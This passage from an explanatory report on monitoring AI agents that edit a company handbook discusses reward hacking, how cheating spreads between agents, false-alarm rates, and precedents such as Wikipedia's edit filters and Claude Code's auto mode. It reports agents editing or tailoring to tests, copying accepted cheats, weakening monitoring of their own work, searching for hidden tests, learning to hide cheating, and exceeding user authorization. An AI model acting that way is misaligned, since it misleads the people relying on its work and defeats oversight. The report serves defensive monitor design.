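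An agent can also pass visible tests and fail the task without trying to cheat. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 large programming projects. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts did not work together. Such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits. Weaker models also had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, so part of what the benchmark calls reward hacking is probably lack of ability, though the effect is the same for someone relying on the program.

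Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, most requests for handbook edits are possible, but a badly chosen invariant can make one impossible. If a manager asks the agent to merge "Travel" and "Expenses" while the monitor requires every heading to survive, the agent can nominally satisfy both by leaving an empty "Travel" heading. In the tests of *RevGuard*, an agent similarly kept an old title in a comment to satisfy a faulty contract.

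### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies often have several agents that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such groups, using programming problems from ImpossibleBench. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each problem had a faulty test, and agents had instructions not to bypass it. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

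In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic label marked each program as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A monitor that refuses a bad edit should therefore not leave the edit where other agents will find it, although Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work stops the spread.

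Even telling agents how code was accepted led more of them to cheat. Of 68 agents told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated without having seen any other agent do so. Of 68 agents not told this, 4 cheated. A company that tells its agents "edits that pass the checks go live" may be encouraging them to aim at passing the checks rather than making correct edits.

After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting a new session for each edit may help. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In teams with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one warning, and 2 of 80 after two. But when the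 record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Agents could not pass these problems honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates do not predict how often agents would copy bad edits to a handbook. A less controlled case suggests that cheating can also spread when nobody plants it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents writing mathematical proofs. Their platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

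Models differ widely in how often they cheat, but their ranking is not consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in up to 85% of its programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. A company should therefore test its agents in the setup it plans to use, including any shared files.

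### Defenses

The simplest defense is to store the checks where the agent cannot change them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. Thaman found that tightening the test environment, for example by removing files that revealed expected answers, cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without reducing success on the tasks. But protecting a check does not improve it. In ImpossibleBench, read-only tests helped most with models that cheated mainly by editing the tests, and did not stop agents from writing code tailored to those tests.

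Agents find it harder to tailor their edits to checks they can't see. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating in ImpossibleBench to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, because they had less guidance. For the handbook, the company could disclose the rules an agent needs, such as which headings must survive, and withhold a changing set of questions about figures and exceptions. The agent must not have access to the hidden checks, since *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that some frontier models search for hidden tests. Refusal messages should also give little detail, or the agent could learn the checks from its failures.

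A limit on retries reduces selection. If each bad attempt has the 5% chance of passing used earlier, the chance that at least one passes is 14% with three attempts and 40% with ten. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating from 33% to 38%. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help worked better for some models. It cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, with a relatively small loss on ordinary tasks, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. This option suits the handbook well, because when a request keeps failing, the rule itself may be bad.

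People can catch losses that no program checks for, but they cannot read everything. Suppose the handbook has 200 rules, and a reviewer compares a random 20 with the baseline. If the agent has damaged ten rules, the reviewer has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one of them. If it has damaged only one, the chance is 10%. Random review is therefore better at detecting widespread damage than a single wrong figure, so a person should always review the most important rules, such as those on pay and notice periods.

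Model reviewers can cover more text, but those in ImpossibleBench detected only 42% to 65% of the cheating on software projects. Hu and colleagues found that having a separate agent review the work reduced the number of cheats delivered, but the agent also rejected some genuine solutions.

Finally, developers can keep the monitor's verdicts out of training. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect checks may learn to exploit the checks' weaknesses, and Vaid cites earlier research in which using a monitor's verdicts as a training reward taught agents to hide their cheating. The drawback is that developers give up an easy source of training data. A reasonable compromise is to train on some checks and reserve others for monitoring. The same caution applies to a company that only fine-tunes an existing model on its accepted edits, since those will include the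 bad edits its monitor missed.

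## False alarms and what they cost

A monitor can correctly pass 97% of acceptable edits and still raise more false alarms than true ones, because acceptable edits are much more common than destructive ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits to a company's handbook, and 20 of them are destructive. The monitor catches 90% of the destructive edits and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. That gives 0.9 × 20 = 18 true alarms and 0.03 × 980 ≈ 29 false ones, so only about 38% of the alarms are correct.

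If *p* is the share of edits that are destructive, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of acceptable edits that it flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table keeps *c* at 90% and *f* at 3% and changes only the number of destructive edits.

| Destructive edits per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
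|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 30 | 3% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 30 | 13% |
| 20 | 18 | 29 | 38% |
| 100 | 90 | 27 | 77% |

A better agent therefore makes a larger share of the same monitor's alarms false. If the company switches from a model that makes 20 destructive edits per 1,000 to one that makes 5, the monitor will miss fewer destructive edits, but seven out of eight alarms will be false.

Adding checks has a similar effect if the monitor raises an alarm whenever any one of them fails. If *n* independent checks each flag 3% of acceptable edits, the combined rate is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. Five checks flag about 14%, or 138 of the 980 acceptable edits. Even if the five together catch all 20 destructive edits, only 13% of the alarms are correct. Real checks overlap, so the combined rate is lower in practice. For example, merging two chapters may break the heading rule, the content ratio and the citation count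 at once but raise only one alarm.

Joining checks with "and" does the opposite. Suppose two independent checks each catch 90% of destructive edits and flag 3% of acceptable ones. If the monitor flags an edit only when both checks do, it raises about one false alarm per 1,000 acceptable edits but catches only 81% of the destructive ones. This can suit learned checks, but it is a bad way to combine exact checks, because each exact check protects something different.

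### Hand-written rules in Java and Python

Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from ordinary software. Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in *How Good Are the Specs?*, monitored 200 open-source Java projects while their tests ran. They used 182 rules that other researchers had written by hand from the documentation of Java's standard library, and 17 rules that software had mined from recorded program runs. They inspected 652 violations of the hand-written rules and 200 of the mined ones. Among the violations they could classify, 82.8% of those for hand-written rules and 97.9% of those for mined rules were false alarms.

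These percentages measure how many alarms were false, not how much acceptable behavior was flagged. For the handbook monitor above, 62% of alarms are false, although it flags only 3% of acceptable edits. The Java projects also had passing test suites, so serious bugs were probably rare, which would raise the share of false alarms.

*How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, a longer account by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, reports that 530 of 640 alarms were false for the hand-written rules and 186 of 190 for the mined ones. The researchers had skipped 21 other hand-written rules, mostly because they were broken or could not reveal real bugs, so the full set would have looked worse. The monitoring was still useful, since developers accepted 76 of the 95 bugs the researchers reported, but only 11 of the 182 hand-written rules had helped to find any.

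A sensible rule can still raise many false alarms. One rule, which researchers had long used as a textbook example, requires a program to check that a list has another item before fetching it. Of the 154 violations that the researchers could classify, 150 were harmless, often because the program had another way to be sure, such as having just checked that the list was not empty. A rule that an agent must open a file before editing it could also wrongly flag an agent whose prompt already contained the whole text.

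A rule's severity label was a poor guide to its accuracy. Alarms from rules labeled "error" were false 91% of the time, compared with 77% for those labeled "warning". When Legunsen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 larger projects, the order reversed, with false alarm rates of 80% for "error" and 88% for "warning". Overall, 86% to 87% of the alarms in the second experiment were false.

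A later study of Python had better results. Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, wrote 73 rules and monitored the tests of 1,463 projects. They inspected 240 distinct violations and judged 103 (42.9%) false, 121 real and 16 too hard to classify. But they chose which violations to inspect with the aim of confirming bugs, and 37 of the 93 problems they reported to developers concerned a way of searching a list that is slow but gives the right answer. Legunsen also worked on this study, so neither follow-up is fully independent of the first.

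Shen and colleagues trace all 103 false alarms to three causes: the rule's author had not thought of a legitimate use, the monitor could not detect a relevant event (such as another library opening a file), or the rule was stricter than the situation required. All three can happen with documents. For example, a monitor that requires the agent to read the current sick-pay rate before changing it will raise a false alarm if the agent read the rate through a tool the monitor does not cover.

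### Invariants inferred from examples

Writing rules by hand is slow, so researchers have built tools that infer them. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the best known of these, Daikon. It has 75 built-in kinds of property, such as "*x* is never zero" or "*x* is at most *y*". Daikon records the values of a program's variables at the start and end of each procedure and tests the properties against them. It discards any property that a recorded value contradicts and reports the rest as likely invariants.

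This method overfits, meaning that it picks up accidents of the examples along with real rules. In one case, Daikon reported that no item in a stack, a structure that removes the newest item first, was ever null (empty). The code allows null items, but the tests had never stored one. In *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014), Daikon used the first tests of a search routine to propose 62 candidate invariants for its loops, most of them wrong. One arose only because the tests had filled the arrays with just two values, 0 and −915.

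Daikon has a check that filters out some false rules. It estimates how likely a property would be to appear by chance in random data, and reports the property only if that probability is low. This helps when there are few observations, but it cannot correct for examples that are all alike. If a program allows null items but a thousand tests never store one, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, so Daikon can still report the false rule that items are never null.

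Suppose the company mines rules from 200 good handbook edits made between March and November. The tool might report that every edit keeps all 40 headings, that the total length stays between 9,700 and 10,400 words, and that every review date falls in 2027. The heading rule is a reasonable default. The length rule will raise a false alarm when the handbook grows past 10,400 words, and the date rule will raise one when someone schedules a review for 2028.

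How often such rules are wrong depends on the program and the tests. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (2019) cites an earlier study in which 83% to 92% of Daikon's inferred conditions were valid, but that study covered only small library classes, and larger test suites gave better results. Daikon did much worse on six large Java projects in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026). Without knowing which tool had produced each invariant, two reviewers examined 50 from Daikon and 50 from Oca, a new tool in which a language model reads the code and proposes the candidates. They found that 38 of Daikon's invariants (76%) held only for the runs observed, compared with 9 of Oca's (18%).

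A model that reads the code can propose rules that reflect the code's purpose. It could also read a handbook and suggest that pay figures should match the employment contract, a rule that no fixed list of numerical patterns would include. But an 18% error rate is still too high to let such rules block edits without review. A wrong invariant causes a false alarm only when a legitimate edit breaks it, so a company may run a bad rule for months without noticing.

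Testing inferred rules on fresh examples works only if the new examples differ from the old. In *ClassInvGen* (2025), wrong invariants from Daikon passed a second set of tests because both sets built their data in similar ways. Similarly, spelling corrections from April would be a poor test of rules inferred from spelling corrections in March. The company needs to test the rules on restructurings, shortened chapters and other unusual but acceptable edits.

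*Verify the Verifier* (2026) shows that screening can work well in a more favorable setting. A language model wrote rules for hardware designs, and 86 of the 167 that reached the final stage were false positives. Checking each rule against a known-good design removed all 86 automatically. That check was formal, so it covered far more behavior than a set of past edits can. Still, replaying accepted edits takes little effort, and a new rule that would have blocked many of them needs rewriting before it is used to block anything.

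Stating when a rule applies, as an edit contract does, also helps reduce false alarms. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) found that program-checking tools raised far fewer false alarms when language models wrote full contracts, including preconditions, than when they wrote only postconditions.

### Refused work, retries and computing time

When a false alarm blocks an edit, the work doesn't get done. The manager still doesn't have the new travel allowance, and the agent may give up, as happened in the tests of *RevGuard* when contracts were too tight. If the agent tries again, the company pays for another attempt, and a bad edit has another chance to get through.

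Someone also has to investigate each alarm. Legunsen and colleagues' reviewers spent between 4 and 54 minutes on each violation, and the researchers estimate that inspecting violations and preparing fixes took over 1,200 hours. The reviewers were unfamiliar with the code, so a manager who knows the handbook should be faster. At five minutes per alarm, the 47 alarms in the opening example would take about four hours, including two and a half hours on edits with nothing wrong.

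Computing time matters less for documents than for running programs. With all 182 hand-written rules, the Java tests took about 4.3 times as long on average, and 7.4 times as long in the second experiment. Shen and colleagues' fastest method made the Python tests take 12.3 times as long on average, with a median of 5.8. Those monitors respond to events throughout a program's run, whereas a handbook monitor runs once per edit, and comparing two lists of headings takes almost no time.

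Inferring rules can also take a lot of time and disk space. Across 11 projects, Daikon needed 2,817 minutes and 827 gigabytes of disk space, even though Arvan and colleagues had to give it reduced recordings for three of the projects. Oca needed 566 minutes, 27 gigabytes and about $55 in model fees.

### People who approve without reading

The most serious harm from false alarms is that people learn to ignore true ones. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and describes how people stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

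Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files.

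Users also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 5% of users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command. Users may likewise disable a monitor that interrupts them too often.

If a monitor only warned managers, and they stopped destructive edits at the testers' rate, the 18 true alarms in the opening example would prevent only two or three of the 20 destructive edits. They would probably prevent more than that, because 38% of the monitor's alarms are right, whereas Claude Code's prompts appeared for routine actions. People also seem to read some requests more closely than others, since Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is a reason to show a manager a few alarms, each with the missing text, rather than a stream of confirmation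 requests.

### Error rates in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode to address approval fatigue by having a language model review actions in the user's place. The model judges whether the user authorized an action and does not compare the old and new versions of a file, so it is not an invariant monitor. It also does not review edits inside the project folder, so it would not catch a changed notice period in a handbook stored there. Its error rates are still a useful comparison because few companies publish such figures for a monitor in daily use.

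The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. A fast first stage answers yes or no and is biased toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so this is the "and" combination in practice.

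| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An "overeager" action goes beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but let more than twice as many overeager actions through. The miss rate is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which did not authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

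Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 reviewed actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), if the errors were independent. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about five alarms in six would be false.

Anthropic limits the damage from false alarms by giving the agent the reason for each refusal. The agent then looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

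In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

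The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on what each costs. If a miss costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and an edit has probability *q* of being destructive, flagging it is worthwhile when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, which means when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false alarm takes £5 of a manager's time, and a missed destructive edit costs £400 on average to find and put right. The company should then flag any edit with more than a 5/405, or 1.2%, chance of being destructive. At this threshold, most of a good monitor's alarms can be false.

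The company rarely has a probability for each edit, but it can compare monitor settings. Suppose the monitor flags any edit that changes more than a certain share of a section's words. The company tests four limits on 1,000 past edits, 20 of which were destructive.

| Limit on words changed | Misses | False alarms | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 118 | £400 | £590 | £990 |
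| **5%** | **2** | **29** | **£800** | **£145** | **£945** |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | £2,000 | £50 | £2,050 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | £4,000 | £10 | £4,010 |

The 5% limit is the best of the four. Tightening it to 2% would catch one more destructive edit but raise 89 more false alarms. Loosening it to 10% would avoid 19 false alarms but miss three more destructive edits. The 5% limit therefore remains the best as long as a miss is between about 6 and 89 times as bad as a false alarm.

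If a miss cost £2,000, as an error in the pay rules might, the 2% limit would be cheaper, at £2,590 compared with £4,145. But this assumes that the manager reads 137 alarms as carefully as 47. If the larger number leads the manager to approve even one more destructive edit without reading it, the extra £2,000 would outweigh the saving. For the pay rules, it might be better to block edits automatically unless they match figures the manager has supplied, because this doesn't rely on the manager reading every alarm carefully.

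The company can also set different limits for different chapters, since a mistake in the section on notice periods does more harm than one in the history of the firm. SilentGuard's 1/(*n* + 2) estimate is a starting figure for a learned check's false alarms, but its fixed limit of 1% does not account for the harm a miss would do.

These calculations are only as reliable as the counts they use. Catching 18 of 20 destructive edits is consistent with a true catch rate from about 70% to 97%, so the company should plant more errors to measure it more precisely. False alarms are easier to count if people can report them, as Wikipedia editors can when a filter wrongly blocks a change. Misses are harder to count because nobody is notified when the monitor accepts an edit, so the company can find them only by checking a sample of accepted edits against their baselines.

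## Lessons from monitors in long use

Wikipedia has had to balance misses against false alarms on live edits since 2009, which makes it the closest precedent for a monitor on a company handbook. Data pipelines, cloud services and aircraft have also long used monitors, and their engineers have made different choices about who writes the rules and what should happen when a check fails.

### Wikipedia's edit filters

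Anyone can change most Wikipedia pages, so the site receives a steady flow of damaging edits, some from vandals and some from newcomers who don't know the site's policies. Before saving an edit, Wikipedia's software checks it against rules called edit filters. These rules can consider the text added or removed, the change in the page's size, and the editor's status. When an edit matches a filter, the software logs it and may also tag it for later review, warn the editor, or refuse to save the change.

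Some of the busiest filters detect the same losses as a handbook monitor. By January 2019, the filter for new users who remove references had matched about 1.6 million times, and the filter for large deletions by new editors about 840,000 times. Neither filter blocked any edits; the first only tagged them, and the second also warned the editor.

Khronos' *Viewing abuse filter 17*, a page on the wiki of a group that maintains graphics standards, gives the rule for large deletions in full. It appears to be a copy of Wikipedia's own. An edit matches if it meets all these conditions:

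- It shrinks an article by more than 5,000 bytes (about 5,000 characters of English) but leaves at least 50.
- The editor's account is new, and the editor is not among the article's recent contributors.
- The editor's summary of the change is under 60 characters and contains no word such as "revert", "clean" or "remove".
- The edit adds fewer than 3,000 characters, does not turn the page into a redirect, and does not mainly remove table rows or similar markup.

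According to the notes attached to the rule, its maintainers raised the size limit to 2,000 bytes to reduce the number of matches, and later to 5,000. They also closed a gap between this filter and the one for blanked pages that let an editor cut an article to exactly 50 bytes without triggering either. Another gap remains in the copies. According to notes Khronos keeps with its copy, the blanking filter covers pages cut from over 500 bytes to under 50. An edit that cuts a 5,000-byte article to 100 bytes therefore triggers neither filter, although its content ratio is 0.02.

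The exemptions make sense for people but would be a mistake for agents. A person who writes "cleaning up duplicate text" is probably doing that, but an agent that has wrongly deleted a chapter may describe the deletion the same way, and the rule would then allow it. The exemption for recent contributors would soon cover the agent, since it edits the same handbook every day.

Warnings worked well on people. In *Abuse Filter is enabled*, Aude (2009) reported that in the first five days, 1,926 new or unregistered users were warned when they tried to blank a page. Of these, 72.2% did not save the change, 24.1% saved it anyway, and 3.7% blanked pages repeatedly. All of them had already pressed the save button, so the warning was probably the reason for most of the abandoned edits. Agents may not respond the same way, since the models tested with SilentGuard usually reported a suspect count even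 after a warning.

Bad rules also caused problems during the launch. Administrators mistakenly created a filter that matched every edit, and it removed the standing of 200 established users before anyone disabled it. The administrators could restore those users because the software had a command for undoing everything a filter had done. Other filters made saving so slow that developers switched the whole system off for a few minutes.

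### How Wikipedia tests and retires its filters

*You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) describes the more careful process that Wikipedia's editors now follow. Anyone can propose a filter, but only edit filter managers, of whom there were 154 in May 2019, can create one. A manager first runs the filter in log-only mode, which records matches without acting on them. Once the log has enough entries, the managers judge whether the problem is common enough to need a filter and whether the rule catches the right edits. They add a warning or a refusal only after this check. Guidelines reserve refusal for edits that nearly all well-meaning editors would reject, or for cases the community has agreed on. In an emergency, a manager can skip the log-only stage but has to watch the log closely.

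Most filters do not last. Of the 954 that editors had created by January 2019, 201 were active, 153 were disabled and 600 were deleted. Many targeted a particular wave of vandalism and became useless when it ended. Old filters left active also slow down saving, because the software tests every edit against every active filter. To limit the delay, it allows the active filters a total of 1,000 conditions.

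A company could copy most of this process. It could run a new rule on the handbook in log-only mode for a month, then read the matches before letting the rule block anything. Retiring rules because they never match would be riskier. A filter for last year's spam is useless once that spam stops, but a rule against deleting the source folder may be worth keeping even if nothing breaks it for years.

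Wikipedia's editors also had to decide whether vandals should be able to read the rules. Their policy is to hide a filter only when a persistent vandal could use its text to get around it. Vaseva and Müller-Birn counted 110 public and 91 hidden filters among those active. The hidden filters mostly reject edits, while the public ones mostly tag them or warn the editor. This is close to the compromise suggested earlier for agents, which is to disclose some rules and withhold others.

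The study describes the system and classifies the filters by purpose, but it does not estimate how many good edits they stop or how much damage they miss.

### ClueBot NG and its false-positive limit

ClueBot NG is a program that scores each Wikipedia edit for signs of vandalism after the edit is live and restores the previous version if the score is high enough. *User:ClueBot NG*, a Wikipedia page by the bot's operators, explains how they set the threshold. They first choose the largest share of good edits they are willing to revert by mistake. A program then finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit, using human-reviewed edits kept out of training.

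| Limit on good edits wrongly reverted | Vandalism caught |
|---|---|
| 0.25% (earlier setting) | About 55% |
| 0.1% (later setting) | About 40% |

The operators say that older bots that relied on lists of bad words and simple rules caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism and still raised many false alarms.

On the 1,000 handbook edits from the previous section, 20 of them destructive, the later setting would raise 8 true alarms and about 1 false one. About 89% of its alarms would be right, compared with 38% for the monitor in that example. But it would miss 12 destructive edits, which at £400 each would cost £4,800, about five times the total cost of the best setting in that section.

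Wikipedia can accept so many misses because people also check the edits. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) studied four periods in early 2011 when ClueBot NG was down for days or weeks. The time it took to revert a bad edit almost doubled. Fewer of the edits made in those periods were reverted at first, but editors eventually caught up. The *WikiSym 2013 retrospective* (2013) in the Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, adds that bots make the vast majority of their reverts within a minute of the edit, and that no other tool made these quick reverts while ClueBot NG was down.

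The bot therefore mainly shortens the time that damage stays visible, and volunteers catch what it misses. A company whose managers never reread the handbook has no such backup, so if its monitor misses a changed notice period, the error may stay until an employee relies on it.

Two of the bot's safeguards would also fail with agents. ClueBot NG does not revert editors who have made many edits and received few warnings. An AI agent could earn that exemption with a hundred good edits and then ruin a chapter, a sudden large loss like those in DELEGATE-52. The bot also reverts the same user on the same page at most once a day. One of its developers explained in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) that this lets people redo edits it wrongly reverted. An agent that retries automatically would get every bad edit through on the second attempt, so only a person should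 be able to override a false alarm.

Other practices do transfer. Administrators can stop the bot by changing one page to "False". Its operators once found that the program collecting training edits processed them differently from the live bot. After they fixed this and retrained the bot, it worked much better. A company that learns limits from past edits should measure length the same way in the trial and in use. For Automoderator, a newer tool of the same kind, Wikimedia advises administrators to start with a threshold such as 0.99, at which the tool rarely acts, and lower it as they check the false alarms. Wikimedia developers estimate a bot's false alarms by counting how many of its reverts someone else later undoes. A company could similarly count how many blocked edits managers approve.

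Wikipedia itself now has to deal with AI agents. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent that created several articles in March 2026 before volunteers recognized the style as machine-written. One was a competent summary, formatted well enough to pass a casual review. Wiki Education, which trains students to edit the site, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that chatbots often cite sources that do not contain the claims they are cited for. A filter for deleted references cannot detect this, because no references are missing.

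### Data checks at Amazon and Google

Large companies also check data before other programs use it. Amazon's Deequ, which Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, lets the team that owns a dataset write tests for it. A team might require that every order has a customer number and that no order number appears twice. Deequ turns each requirement into a measurement. If 9,990 of 10,000 orders have a customer number, completeness is 0.999, and a rule that requires 1 fails. Deequ can also compare measurements across versions, so a team can set a minimum number of records relative to an earlier version, much like a content ratio.

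Amazon runs these tests on each new version of a dataset. If one fails, the system can withhold that version from the programs that depend on it and notify the dataset's owners. Deequ can also suggest rules based on a sample of the data, and the owners then review them. The paper mostly measures speed, so it is better evidence that such checks run fast enough on very large datasets than that they catch most errors.

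*Data Validation for Machine Learning* by Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) describes a Google system that checks data for machine-learning models. Hundreds of the company's product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. To show why such checks are needed, the paper describes a programming error that sets one input to −1 for some users. Nothing crashes at any stage, but the model makes worse predictions, and the error spreads to the next model when those users' records become training data.

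The system infers a schema, which describes the expected data, from an early batch, and engineers correct the schema. When a later batch violates it, the system reports the anomaly and may propose a schema change. An engineer then decides whether the data or the rule is wrong. Teams keep the schema under version control, so they can see who changed a rule and when.

Google also checks for shifts in how often each value occurs. Standard statistical tests are a poor fit, because with millions of records they flag differences too small to matter. The system instead uses the largest change in any one value's share:

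*d*(*p*, *q*) = maxᵢ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of value *i* in the two batches. If phones account for 30% of orders on Monday and 34% on Tuesday, and no other source's share changes by more, the distance is 0.04. An engineer can choose a limit for this number without knowing any statistics.

A handbook monitor could use the same routine for its rules, except that a person, not the agent, must decide when the software proposes to relax a rule that an edit has broken. The measurements are less suitable for a handbook because they describe whole batches, in which one wrong record among a million hardly matters. An error in a single figure in the handbook's section on notice can matter a great deal, yet it would barely change any average.

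### Checking logs at Amazon Web Services

AWS uses a more exact kind of rule. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes how AWS engineers specify some services in P, a language that represents a system as components exchanging messages. Before anyone builds the service, P's tools search the design's possible behaviors for one that breaks a stated rule. This search can find errors in the design, but programmers may still write code that departs from the design.

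A tool called PObserve addresses that gap by reading the running code's logs and checking whether the specification allows the recorded sequence of events. Suppose the specification for a storage service requires every read to return the latest completed write. If the log shows that version 2 of a file was in place at 10:00:01 and that a read begun at 10:00:02 returned version 1, the service has violated the specification.

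PObserve detects a faulty read only after it has happened, so it does not prevent the read, but it gives engineers the exact sequence of events to investigate. Brooker and Desai value it because engineers can use the same specification in both design and operation. They do not report how many faults it has found or how often its alarms are false.

After-the-fact checks suit rules that a blocking monitor cannot enforce, such as *Soteria*'s requirement that the agent read a file back after writing it. A nightly check of the log can find every write that had no later read. The harness has to write the log, because an agent could leave things out of its own. AWS has a complete description of correct behavior, and its engineers can define exactly which reads are right. Most companies lack such a description, since nobody can define, for example, which rewordings of a sick-pay policy are right.

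### Flight monitors and a trusted fallback

Monitors for aircraft software must catch problems while the software is running. Copilot, a monitoring language developed with NASA funding, lets engineers write rules about values that change over time, such as "the airspeed sensors agree to within a set margin". *Copilot: A Hard Real-Time Runtime Monitor* (Pike, Goodloe and colleagues, 2010) explains that the language is translated into C programs that need a fixed amount of memory and a predictable amount of time at each step. Without those limits, a monitor could delay the flight software and cause a failure.

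A Copilot monitor reads the flight program's variables on a schedule without changing its code. When a rule fails, the monitor calls a function that the engineers chose in advance. Because it only samples the variables, it can miss a value that goes wrong and recovers between two readings. A handbook monitor avoids this problem if every edit has to pass through it. Published trials of Copilot have mainly used test rigs and small experimental aircraft, so they show that the monitors fit the constraints of flight software, but not how many accidents they would prevent.

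Detecting a fault in flight is of little use without something safe to do next. The Simplex design, which Sha (2001) sets out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, provides it in the form of a second controller. A complex controller flies the aircraft well but may have faults. A simple one flies it less well, but engineers understand it thoroughly. They calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the aircraft back to stable flight:

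*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1

Here *x* lists each measurement's deviation from its target, and the matrix *P* comes from analysis of the simple controller. In the simplest case, with two measurements, the condition is *x*₁² + *x*₂² ≤ 1. If the deviations are 0.6 and 0.7, the sum of their squares is 0.85 and the complex controller stays in charge. If its next command would change the deviations to 0.8 and 0.7, the sum would be 1.13, so the simple controller takes over before that happens. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a backup controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

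Another of Sha's examples is closer to editing. A fast program for sorting lists may contain bugs, so it may rearrange items only through a trusted routine that can swap them but cannot add, alter or delete any. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, a slow but simple program sorts it again. An agent asked to reorder the handbook's chapters could likewise use a tool that moves whole sections but cannot change their text, which would leave far less for the monitor to check.

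For most other edits, there is no simple trusted writer to take over from the agent. But a handbook, unlike an aircraft, can safely stay as it is for a while, so the previous version serves as the fallback. This is no longer safe once the old text becomes wrong. If a new law raises the minimum notice period, a monitor that keeps blocking the update leaves staff with the wrong rule, and a person needs to step in.

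### Ariane 5

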